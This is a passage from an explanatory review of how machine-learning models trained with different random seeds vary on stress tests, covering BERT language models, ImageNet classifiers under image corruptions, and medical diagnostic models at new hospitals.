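The families differ a lot on some tests. For each test, D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic, which compares the variation between families with the variation inside them. With twenty copies per family, a standard formula turns F into a rough estimate of the share of variance that comes from pretraining:

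p = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20).

The share p is about 0.55 for the matched spelling test (F = 25.1), 0.48 for negation (F = 19.6), and 0.16 for HANS (F = 5.0). For accuracy on matched MNLI, it is about 0.03. These shares are uncertain because there are only five families, but the pretraining seed seems to matter far more for spelling and negation than for HANS. It hardly affects the in-distribution score.

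If the effects of the two seeds simply add up, the pooled correlation between tests A and B is roughly

r = √(p_A p_B) × r_pre + √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)) × r_fine,

where r_pre is the correlation across pretrainings and r_fine the correlation across fine-tunings of one pretrained model. For spelling and negation, the two square roots are about 0.51 and 0.48. The reported correlation of 0.4 could arise from an r_pre of 0.8 and no correlation at all among fine-tunings. It could equally arise the other way round.

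Which of these possibilities is true affects how a developer should choose a model. A developer who has fine-tuned one pretrained BERT twenty times needs to know r_fine. If it is zero, choosing the copy that does best on the spelling test will not help on the negation test. A developer who can pretrain several models would gain from comparing families, but only if the true r_pre is high, and the study estimates it from only five families. With five families, two unrelated tests will show a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in ten.

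Pooling also makes the results look more precise than they are. For example, the 95% interval for the correlation between MNLI and HANS runs from −0.14 to 0.27, which is about what the usual formula gives for a hundred independent models. The true uncertainty is larger where families account for half the variance.

This problem affects the near-zero correlations for HANS less. Most of the variation in HANS scores comes from the fine-tuning seed, so the pooled correlations mainly reflect differences between copies within a family. A positive relationship at one stage, pretraining or fine-tuning, could still cancel a negative one at the other, and only separate correlations for each family would rule that out.

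### Gender stereotypes and the pretraining seed

The same study tested whether models link occupations to genders. In one task, a model rates how similar two sentences are. For many occupations, the researchers compared how similar the model rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to a sentence such as "a doctor is walking". They then correlated the differences between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. If a copy has a high correlation, its ratings closely follow real employment patterns, even though the occupation doesn't specify the gender of the person in the sentence.

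Across a hundred copies fine-tuned for the similarity task, that correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Performance on the ordinary tests was nearly constant. Copies that did better on the ordinary test were slightly more stereotyped on the similarity task (Spearman correlation 0.21) and hardly more so on the pronoun task (0.08). The two tasks used separately fine-tuned models that share only the five pretrainings, so a single copy can't be followed from one task to the other.

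The researchers also tested the five pretrained models without fine-tuning on StereoSet, a benchmark that checks whether a model prefers stereotyped completions of a text. The models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the benchmark's public ranking at the time, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

Five pretraining runs are too few to learn much about the effect of the pretraining seed. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller version of BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the weights. Each run took about four and a half days on sixteen of Google's specialised chips, which helps explain why most studies repeat only the fine-tuning.

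Sellam and colleagues' main case study also concerned pronouns and occupations. They kept the pretrained weights frozen and trained only a small classifier on top, five times for each pretraining run. Gender correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, an even wider range than in the earlier study, while accuracy on the same sentences stayed close to 62.6%. Some of the variation came from the classifiers, but they attribute a large part of it to pretraining. Fine-tuning a single downloaded model many times, as McCoy and colleagues did, therefore misses the variation due to pretraining.

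Further pretraining on text with pronoun genders randomly swapped lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 and left accuracy almost unchanged. This shows underspecification on a single stress test, but not whether the less stereotyped pretraining runs would also have done better on negation or spelling.

On ordinary tasks, the original BERT weights beat all 25 models at spotting duplicate questions but did worse than all 25 at answering questions about a passage. Sellam and colleagues could not reproduce the original training exactly, so these differences may not be due to the seed.

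### Other models, and correlations over time

Other models also vary widely across seeds. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained eight models with ten seeds each and tested them on HANS, the Naik suite and several other collections. Six of the models are from BERT's generation: BERT, RoBERTa (the same design with more pretraining) and XLNet (a similar model with a different pretraining task), each in two sizes. The table shows the standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points.

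| Model | MNLI | HANS | Negation | Numerical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.65 | 3.76 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.12 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 3.39 |
| XLNet, base | 0.28 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 4.31 |
| BERT, large | 0.17 | 1.78 | 1.55 | 4.20 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.17 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 5.25 |
| XLNet, large | 0.20 | 1.22 | 3.25 | 3.63 |

The more accurate models were not clearly more stable. Large RoBERTa had the highest MNLI accuracy of the six, at 90.0%, and also the widest spread on numerical reasoning. The HANS figures are for the average over all of HANS, including categories that hardly vary and categories that move in opposite directions, so they look small beside the 12 points that McCoy and colleagues found. ESIM, an older model, had a spread of only 0.15 on HANS because all ten copies scored near chance, averaging 49.9%.

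Some stress tests were as stable as the ordinary tests. Scores on a collection of harder examples from SNLI, an older inference dataset, had a spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points for the six models in the table. Researchers had generated most of the unstable tests from templates. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the extra variance to groups of similar examples that a copy tends to get right or wrong together.

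Zhou and colleagues also report low correlations between datasets, and it is easy to take these for cross-test correlations across seeds. They measured something else. During each training run they saved 117 checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at successive moments. For each pair of datasets, they calculated a Spearman correlation over the checkpoints of one run and then averaged the results over the ten seeds. With A(t, s) as the score on test A at checkpoint t of the run with seed s, the two quantities are:

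- Checkpoint correlation: for each seed s, correlate A(t, s) with B(t, s) over all checkpoints t, then average over s.
- Cross-test correlation: take the final checkpoint of every run, and correlate A with B over all seeds s.

The checkpoint correlation measures only whether two scores rise and fall together while one model trains. It can be high when the correlation across seeds is low, and vice versa. Suppose that scores on tests A and B both climb steadily in every run, from 40% to about 60%. The checkpoint correlation will be close to 1. But if three finished models score 62% and 58%, 60% and 60%, and 58% and 62% on A and B, the correlation across seeds is −1. If scores instead fluctuate independently on each test from one checkpoint to the next, but some runs stay ahead on both tests throughout, the checkpoint correlation will be near zero and the correlation across seeds will be high.

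Checkpoint correlations between the ordinary test sets were above 0.95. Zhou and colleagues found much lower correlations for most other pairs, especially MNLI or SNLI with the word-overlap or numerical-reasoning test. This is good evidence against using MNLI accuracy to decide when to stop training if the aim is to do well on those tests. Even choosing the checkpoint on a held-out part of the stress test itself did not reliably reduce the spread across seeds. However, these correlations provide very little evidence about whether a seed that does well on one stress test does well on others.

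### Later models

These results are for models from around 2018 to 2020, and the particular scores don't describe current systems. Newer models correctly classify most of the examples on which McCoy's copies differed. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that DeBERTa-v3, a later BERT-style model, scored 98.5% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI. When accuracy is typically that high, copies have little room to differ. RoBERTa was already much better than BERT on these examples, and Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among its fine-tuned copies.

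Even for BERT, the result depends on training length. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) compared five sizes of BERT and found that the larger ones relied less on word overlap, and that this reliance generally declined with longer fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues used the usual three passes through the training data. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also uses three, but notes that training for more than ten improves HANS accuracy significantly.

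However, more training may not help every copy. Juneja and colleagues followed a hundred copies of BERT as they learned to recognise duplicate questions, and found two groups as well. Late in training, copies near the boundary of the weaker group sometimes moved towards the better one, while those near its centre moved further into the weaker group.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion weights. They trained each model on examples from either MNLI or SNLI and tested it on seven other datasets, including HANS. A model can do well on one dataset and badly on another. For example, the largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a test made of sentences with rearranged words, where guessing gives 50%.

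They then removed the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy could explain. For each test, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's score from its in-distribution score, and kept the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between these differences. If it is positive, checkpoints that do better than predicted on one test also tend to do so on the other.

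The partial correlations followed no consistent pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not have stronger correlations, and the choice between MNLI and SNLI as training data made little difference. This is consistent with the simple calculation in the previous section, in which a correlation depends on the training procedure as well as on the two tests.

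The experiment by Boglioni and colleagues differs from the D'Amour experiment in more than its newer models. They had only three runs for each setting and correlated scores across the checkpoints of those runs, so their results, like those of Zhou and colleagues, mainly describe how scores move during training. They also fine-tuned on very few examples, 128 for their main accuracy figures, and in-distribution scores sometimes varied widely between runs. The largest OLMo2 model averaged 87.4% on MNLI with a standard deviation of 12 points across its three runs, whereas a study of underspecification needs copies that score nearly the same on the ordinary test.

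*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on ordinary tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests, partly to check a popular belief that 42 is a good seed. No seed was best on every task. Each task needs its own fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence about whether one finished model keeps its rank when the data change.

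## Image classifiers on corrupted and unusual photographs

Stress tests for language models usually differ in both their sentences and the skill they test. With photographs, an experimenter can blur, pixelate or brighten the same set of pictures, so that the tests differ only in the type of damage. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* made this comparison with fifty copies of ResNet-50 and thirty copies of a larger model, each trained from a different seed. It appears to be the only study to report how performance on one type of image damage correlates with performance on another across seeds.

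Both models learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which range from dog breeds to kitchen tools. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, and the in-distribution test has 50,000 others. Guessing at random would give 0.1% accuracy.

### ImageNet-C and ObjectNet

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They wrote programs that damage the 50,000 test photographs in fifteen ways, called corruptions, and sorted these into four groups.

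| Group | Corruptions | Examples of what they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Poor light, errors in stored bits |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a fast-moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a low-resolution picture, saving a file at low quality |

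Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 test sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model performs on corruptions that were not in its training data.

Their standard score, the corruption error, combines the severities. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) is the error rate of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, then

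CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)],

usually written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. Many papers then report only the average over all fifteen corruptions, which conceals whether a model that copes well with blur also copes well with snow. D'Amour and colleagues instead used plain accuracy on single corruptions at the highest severity.

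ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, contains real photographs with no artificial damage. Paid volunteers photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the object's rotation, the room and the camera angle, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. The dataset covers 313 types of object, 113 of which match ImageNet categories.

### How much the copies differed

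D'Amour and colleagues trained the fifty ResNet-50 models from scratch, so the seed determined all the starting weights. They also took one BiT (Big Transfer) model, which Google had pretrained on a private collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet thirty times. These runs varied both the seed and the initialisation scheme (the rule for setting the new starting weights), so the differences among the BiT copies come from slightly more than chance.

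The table gives average accuracy and seed spread, both in percentage points. The four corruptions are at severity five.

| Test | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, mean | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelate | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
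| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The spread of 0.1 on ordinary photographs is typical. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet with fifty seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.11 points. The best and worst of his fifty standard ResNet-50 models were 0.44 points apart.

The accuracy of the fifty ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated photographs roughly follow a bell curve, the worst copy would score about 14% and the best about 25%. ResNet-50 accuracy varied much less on the other tests in the table. Compared with ordinary photographs, it varied seven or eight times as much on contrast and motion blur, three times as much on brightness and twice as much on ObjectNet. These ratios are approximate because the published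 figure for variation on ordinary photographs, 0.1, is rounded.

Some of this variation could arise because the tests are harder. Dividing each spread by the average error rate, as Ginjala and colleagues did for speech, gives 0.4% on ordinary photographs, 3.0% on pixelated ones and 0.8 to 0.9% on the other three corruptions. The figure for ObjectNet is 0.3%, no higher than for ordinary photographs. So the copies can perform similarly even on a very difficult test whose photographs are very unlike the training data.

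Two copies of a model can also have similar accuracy but give different answers on individual pictures. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to about 16% of the ImageNet photographs and about half of those in ObjectNet. Some of the disagreement on ObjectNet is expected, because a model that is wrong three times out of four can be wrong in many different ways. Even so, two copies with the same ObjectNet score can't be relied on to give the same label to a given picture.

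Models of different designs also perform differently on pixelated images. In the results of Hendrycks and Dietterich, two older networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, have similar error rates on ordinary photographs (27.6% and 30.2%). Their corruption errors differ by three points or less on motion blur, brightness and contrast. On pixelation, VGG-19 has a corruption error of 102, slightly worse than AlexNet, and ResNet-18 has 80. Performance on pixelated images seems to vary independently of general performance, both between designs and between seeds.

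### Whether the copies kept their order

D'Amour and colleagues found that a copy's accuracy on each corruption correlated only weakly with its accuracy on ordinary photographs and on other corruptions. Every 95% confidence interval included zero, for both ResNet-50 and BiT. For example, a copy that was unusually good at pixelated photographs was not detectably better or worse than average at motion blur.

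That statement covers ten correlations for each model: four between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on a corruption, and six between accuracy on two corruptions. If an interval includes zero, the measured correlation lies roughly between −0.28 and 0.28 with fifty copies, or between −0.36 and 0.36 with thirty, although the true values could lie somewhat outside those ranges. The result rules out the near-perfect agreement that would let one corruption substitute for another, but not modest correlations like those between some of the BERT tests.

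The paper's text describes these as Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves, but the figure caption describes them as Spearman correlations. If one copy scores far above the others on two tests, and the other forty-nine rank in unrelated orders, the Pearson correlation can be high while the Spearman correlation stays near zero. Both are likely to be small when the scores show no pattern, so the inconsistency probably doesn't affect the conclusion, but it matters when comparing these values with the Spearman correlations for BERT.

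The low correlation between pixelation and motion blur is a little surprising, because both remove fine detail and copies that rely on fine detail might be expected to suffer from both. However, pixelation also adds a grid of sharp edges between blocks, and motion blur smears the picture along only one axis. Either effect could depend on its own free direction. Earlier training experiments also suggest that similar-looking damage can affect a network quite differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which fine-tuning networks on one type of blur was not enough to make them robust to other types.

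Some changes to a network make it more robust in general. When Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images whose local contrast they had evened out, its corruption error fell slightly on nearly every corruption, and the average went from 76.7 to 74.5. The weak correlations suggest that changing the seed of a standard ResNet-50 mostly doesn't have such a general effect.

### ObjectNet and ordinary accuracy

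ObjectNet scores correlated more strongly with ordinary accuracy than the corruption scores did. The correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71), and only BiT's interval excludes zero. A copy slightly better at recognising objects in ordinary photographs would plausibly also be slightly better when the objects are in odd positions, since the pictures themselves are undamaged. The two intervals overlap a great deal, so there is no firm evidence that the correlation differs between the two models.

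The BiT correlation has little practical value because the copies hardly differ on ordinary photographs. A copy that scores one standard deviation above the mean on those photographs, about a tenth of a point, would on average score a quarter of a point above the mean on ObjectNet.

Knowing how ordinary accuracy correlates with each stress test is almost no help in predicting whether copies that do well on ObjectNet also do well on corrupted images. If BiT's ordinary accuracy correlates at 0.47 with ObjectNet accuracy and at zero with accuracy on the contrast test, the correlation between the two tests could be anything from −0.88 to 0.88.

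Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial shifts, such as image corruptions, often carried over little or not at all to shifts in real photographs. These models differed in design and training, so the same may not hold for models that differ only in random seed.

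### What pretraining changed

BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, averaging 46% rather than 9% on low-contrast images and 52% rather than 10% on motion blur. Even with pretraining on 300 million images, BiT's thirty copies differed in how well they handled corrupted images. The spread in their scores was smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelated images (0.8 points versus 2.4) but larger on low-contrast images (1.9 points versus 0.8). BiT's copies varied most on low-contrast images, where the spread was nearly twenty times that on ordinary photographs.

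The spread on contrast may have increased partly because BiT gets almost half of the low-contrast images right. Most ResNet-50 copies fail on nearly all of them, which leaves little room for one copy to do much better than another. This cannot fully explain the increase, because accuracy on pixelated images also moved away from the bottom of the scale, yet its spread shrank. Which corruption is most sensitive to the seed seems to depend as much on the training procedure as on the corruptions themselves.

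BiT differs from ResNet-50 in size and design as well as in training data, so the extra data may not be responsible for the changes. Also, all thirty copies were fine-tuned from one pretrained network, so their differences don't include the variation that a new pretraining seed would cause, which was large for BERT on some tests. Thirty separately pretrained copies of BiT might differ much more, and their scores on different corruptions might be more or less closely related.

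### Four corruptions out of fifteen

Of the fifteen corruptions, the study uses one from the blur group, one from weather, two from digital and none from noise. It therefore covers six of the 105 possible pairs of corruptions at any one severity.

The missing pairs include the ones most likely to correlate. Gaussian noise and shot noise look alike, as do defocus blur and zoom blur, and no two of the four corruptions are that similar. The strongest correlations for BERT were between closely related tests, so an image study that omits all such pairs is likely to find weaker correlations. The van company would want to know about blur and snow, but that pair is also missing.

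The tests used only the highest severity, five. At that level, a ResNet-50 copy still recognises roughly one photograph in ten on contrast and motion blur, so its scores on those two tests depend on a small share of the photographs. Accuracy on less damaged photographs would probably follow ordinary accuracy more closely, because they are more like the training data. Comparing the copies' scores on pixelation at severities four and five would also have helped check whether that test ranks them consistently, as comparing the two antonym tests did for BERT.

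Correlations may also be weak because each test uses a finite set of images, so chance affects the scores. This matters most where copies of a model differ least. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) separated chance from differences that would persist on new images in 1,000 ImageNet models. The persistent differences were small on ordinary photographs and larger under distribution shift.

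### Later experiments with many seeds

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a training method for robustness to corruptions and includes a small seed experiment on ResNet-18. It reports average accuracy over the corruptions for eight seeds, on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2-C, which applies the same corruptions to a newer set of photographs. The table lists the copies from best to worst on ImageNet-C.

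| Seed | ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2-C | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 |
| 7 | 35.8 | 27.0 | 68.2 |
| 5 | 35.4 | 26.6 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 35.3 | 26.6 | 68.5 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 26.5 | 68.4 |
| 6 | 35.0 | 26.4 | 68.2 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 26.3 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 34.2 | 25.8 | 68.5 |

The eight copies rank in the same order on both corrupted sets, apart from one tie. Average robustness to these corruptions is therefore a trait of each copy that carries over to new pictures. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to it, since its Spearman correlation with the ImageNet-C score is only about 0.1. But because both sets use the same corruptions, the matching rankings don't show whether a copy that resists blur also resists snow.

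The spread in the copies' average scores hints at some positive correlation between corruption types. Across the eight copies, the average over the fifteen types has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. If a copy's results on the types were unrelated, highs and lows would partly cancel, and a typical single type would need a standard deviation of about √15 × 1.0, or 3.9 points, to produce that figure. This is more than D'Amour and colleagues found on any corruption. But the calculation depends heavily on seed 8. Without that copy, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.5, and the required figure drops to 1.9 points, which is not implausible. The training method may also matter. If it works better in some runs than in others, it would shift scores on many corruptions together, which retraining an ordinary ResNet-50 would not do.

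In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) trained a larger set of copies, 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. They scored each copy on 19 types of corruption, the 15 in ImageNet-C and one extra for each of its four groups. Accuracy varied significantly between copies, and they tested whether the networks' internal activity on ordinary images could predict those differences. For each corruption, they measured how much each layer's activity in the other copies differed from that in the most accurate copy, then correlated that difference with the gap in accuracy.

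Ding and colleagues' best measure of distance between models' internal activity had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with performance on the corrupted images, compared with 0.55 for McCoy's hundred BERT models on the lexical-overlap examples. The BERT models fall into groups that handle those examples differently, but the image results show no sign of comparable groups. This is consistent with the image models differing along many separate dimensions, though Ding and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the image scores were harder to predict because they varied less. Their analysis relates each corruption to internal activity but does not compare the corruptions with one another.

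Studies that compare different designs cannot show whether a seed that does well on one stress test does well on others, and their results conflict. *Accuracy on the Line* found strong correlations between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data for a wide range of models. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested every distinct network in a large catalogue of small designs on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that rankings on different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated.

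A much better seed study could use networks that already exist. Schürholt and colleagues have published 1,000 small networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 in a single configuration, each from a different seed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recomputed the final predictions of all 1,000 on the ordinary test images. Running the networks on the 19 corruptions would require no new training and would give 171 correlations between corruptions at each severity, each with a margin of error of about 0.06.

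## Medical models on new cameras, patients and hospitals

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is in much the same position as the van company. The developer can test copies of the model on data from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and perhaps from one or two others, but the buyer has its own cameras, laboratory and routines. Researchers have measured how much copies of several kinds of medical model differ in a new setting. They also compared copies at two hospitals absent from training, but only for one of the models below, a detector of breast cancer in tissue slides.

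### An unfamiliar retinal camera

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes three clinical studies, one of them on diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The researchers took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it ten times on retinal photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random initialisation. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used 287 photographs from a fifth type. Clinics with few doctors are the most likely users of such a model, and they may well own a camera that the developer never tried.

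The score was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen eye with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten AUCs varied more on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test of 3,712 photographs. The fifth camera's test was smaller, which makes scores noisier, so D'Amour and colleagues checked whether this could easily explain the wider spread. They compared the two standard deviations, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.007. The spread was also wider on the fifth camera than on most of the familiar camera types individually.

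They also compared the calibration of two of the copies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the eyes it gives a 30% risk have the disease. The two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras and clearly different calibration on the fifth. If a clinic refers every patient above a fixed risk, the choice of copy could change how many patients it refers. The AUC would not show this difference, because it depends only on how a model ranks the eyes by risk. A copy may therefore do well on AUC and badly on calibration, or the reverse, even on the same photographs.

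### Ten copies across skin types

The skin study's model identifies skin conditions from ordinary clinical photographs. The researchers again made ten copies, this time with different random weights in the layers they added for fine-tuning. They split the test photographs by the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify skin by how it responds to sunlight. The scale runs from type I (the palest) to type VI (the darkest).

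Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall, but each skin type has fewer photographs than the whole test, and this alone makes its scores vary more. To account for this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs many times, each time producing random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. If the scores for a real group vary no more than those for random groups of that size, the group's size alone could explain the variation.

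| Skin type | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV stands out, and only slightly. If skin type had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. These results, which D'Amour and colleagues call exploratory, are the weakest evidence of seed effects among the three clinical studies.

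Correlations between the copies' scores on different skin types would also be hard to interpret, because overall accuracy is an average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by size. If all copies have the same overall accuracy, a copy that does better than the average copy on one skin type must do worse on at least one other. With only two groups, the correlation would be exactly −1, whatever the copies had learned. A negative correlation is therefore not by itself evidence that learning to do better on one skin type makes a model worse on another.

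### Kidney injury and hospital routine

The third study used medical records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among hospital patients. In 2019 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues published a model that predicts the injury up to 48 hours ahead. It detected 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that led to dialysis. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the model on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The dataset divides these records into six-hour blocks.

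Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning, as part of a large routine set of blood tests. When staff want to watch a patient more closely, they often order extra measurements at other hours with a smaller set of tests. The timing of a measurement and the other tests ordered with it are therefore signs of how worried the staff are. A model can use these signs, but staff at another hospital may time and group tests differently.

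D'Amour and colleagues built two stress tests to measure this reliance. The first shifted each patient's whole record by a fixed number of hours. The second did the same and also deleted every blood test outside a basic set of seven. If a model used only the patient's physiology, its predictions should hardly change in either test. The researchers acknowledge that the tests don't isolate this reliance perfectly, since kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the deleted blood tests carry some medical information.

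The researchers trained fifteen models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network (a network that reads a record step by step). On the ordinary test, the models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a 100-point measure that rewards finding true cases without raising false alarms. Their scores were lower and more spread out on the altered records, most of all on records with both changes. Part of that spread comes from the type of network, because the models differ in type as well as seed.

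A closer comparison used two models with the same type of network that differed only in their random seed. One reacted to the changes far more than the other. Both changed some of their decisions about whether to raise an alarm, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

The researchers also trained a version of the model without information about the time of day, and it did just as well on the ordinary test. So the model's reliance on the time of day comes from underspecification, unlike the skin-cancer classifiers' reliance on surgical ink.

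D'Amour and colleagues report no cross-test correlations for any of the three medical models. The retinal study has only one unseen camera. The two kidney tests would probably correlate anyway, because the second contains the first. These studies provide evidence only about how much results vary between seeds, and that evidence is tentative for the skin model.

### Tumour patches from five hospitals

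*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. One of its tasks comes closer to the van company's question. It is adapted from Camelyon17, a set of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The model classifies squares of tissue, each 96 pixels wide, by whether they contain tumour. Half of them do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The 455,954 squares come from five hospitals. Three supply the training data, the fourth supplies the validation data and the fifth supplies the final test data.

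Tissue is nearly transparent, so laboratories stain it before examining it, usually with one dye that turns cell nuclei blue or purple and another that turns the rest pink. The exact colours depend on the dyes, the staining time and the scanner. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on similar slides which suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals, though patients and scanners also differ.

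Depending on how slides are stained, copies could rank in similar or opposite orders at two hospitals. Suppose that every copy classifies a square partly by how dark its nuclei are, and that the seed slightly shifts the darkness threshold for reporting a tumour. On slides from the training hospitals, most nuclei are well above or below the threshold, so the shift hardly matters. Elsewhere, the copies with the highest thresholds will miss the most tumours if the slides are paler, and raise the fewest false alarms if they are darker. The copies would therefore rank in much the same order at two hospitals with pale slides, but in roughly opposite orders if one hospital's slides were pale and the other's dark. Real models use many cues besides darkness, so the actual correlation could fall anywhere between these extremes.

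### Ten seeds at two new hospitals

Koh and colleagues trained ten copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, from scratch with different seeds. The table gives the average accuracy and the spread across seeds, in percentage points.

| Data | Mean accuracy | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9 | 3.1 |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3 | 6.4 |

The ten copies varied more on familiar data than the image classifiers in the previous section did. Their spread was 5.2 points at the training hospitals, compared with about 0.1 points for the classifiers on ordinary photographs. At the fifth hospital it was not much higher, at 6.4 points. A single poor run could account for much of the spread at the training hospitals. If nine copies had equal scores and the tenth scored about 17 points lower, the standard deviation would be about 5.2. Still, these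 results do not show the usual pattern of a narrow spread on familiar data and a far wider one on unfamiliar data.

Koh and colleagues plotted each of the ten copies' accuracy at the fourth hospital against its accuracy at the fifth. The van company needs the same kind of comparison, with blur and snow in place of the two unseen hospitals. Accuracy varied much more between copies at the fifth hospital than at the fourth.

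Part of the reason is early stopping. During each run, the researchers scored the model on the fourth hospital at intervals and kept the version with the highest score. If a run was doing badly there at the end of training, they would use an earlier, better version instead. This raises the scores at the fourth hospital and brings them closer together, but doesn't have that effect at the fifth.

If each run produced five versions whose scores at the fourth hospital varied independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, keeping the best of the five would raise the average score there by about 5.8 points and reduce the standard deviation to about 3.3. It would also weaken the correlation between the hospitals' scores. A correlation of 0.8 among randomly chosen versions would fall to about 0.67 among the selected ones, and a correlation of 0.5 would fall to about 0.36. Successive versions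 of a real model resemble one another, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Early stopping also complicates the fifth hospital's scores. Runs stop at different times, so two copies' scores there can differ partly because one copy trained longer. A cleaner experiment would train every copy for the same length of time and use neither hospital to decide when to stop.

Ten copies are also too few to estimate the correlation well. If performance at the two hospitals were unrelated, a sample of ten would still show a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. A reader could see a very close relationship in the plot, but couldn't tell a moderate one from none.

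### Seeds and network designs

*Accuracy on the Line* describes a much larger set of 461 models for the same task. The study generally found strong correlations, but Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions. Among models that scored about 95% at the training hospitals, accuracy at the fifth hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%.

The models differed in design as well as seed, and either could have contributed to that range. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained each model ten times and averaged the results, which should remove most of the variation that seeds cause. If single runs had the 6.4-point spread that Koh and colleagues found, an average of ten would vary by only about 2 points. The range was still wide after averaging, so most of it must come from differences between the models other than the seed.

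The table shows how well a straight line fitted across the models predicted accuracy at the fifth hospital from accuracy at the training hospitals, again measured by R².

| Training method | Single runs | Averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early, using the training hospitals | not given | 0.77 |
| Stopped early, using the fourth hospital | not given | 0.46 |
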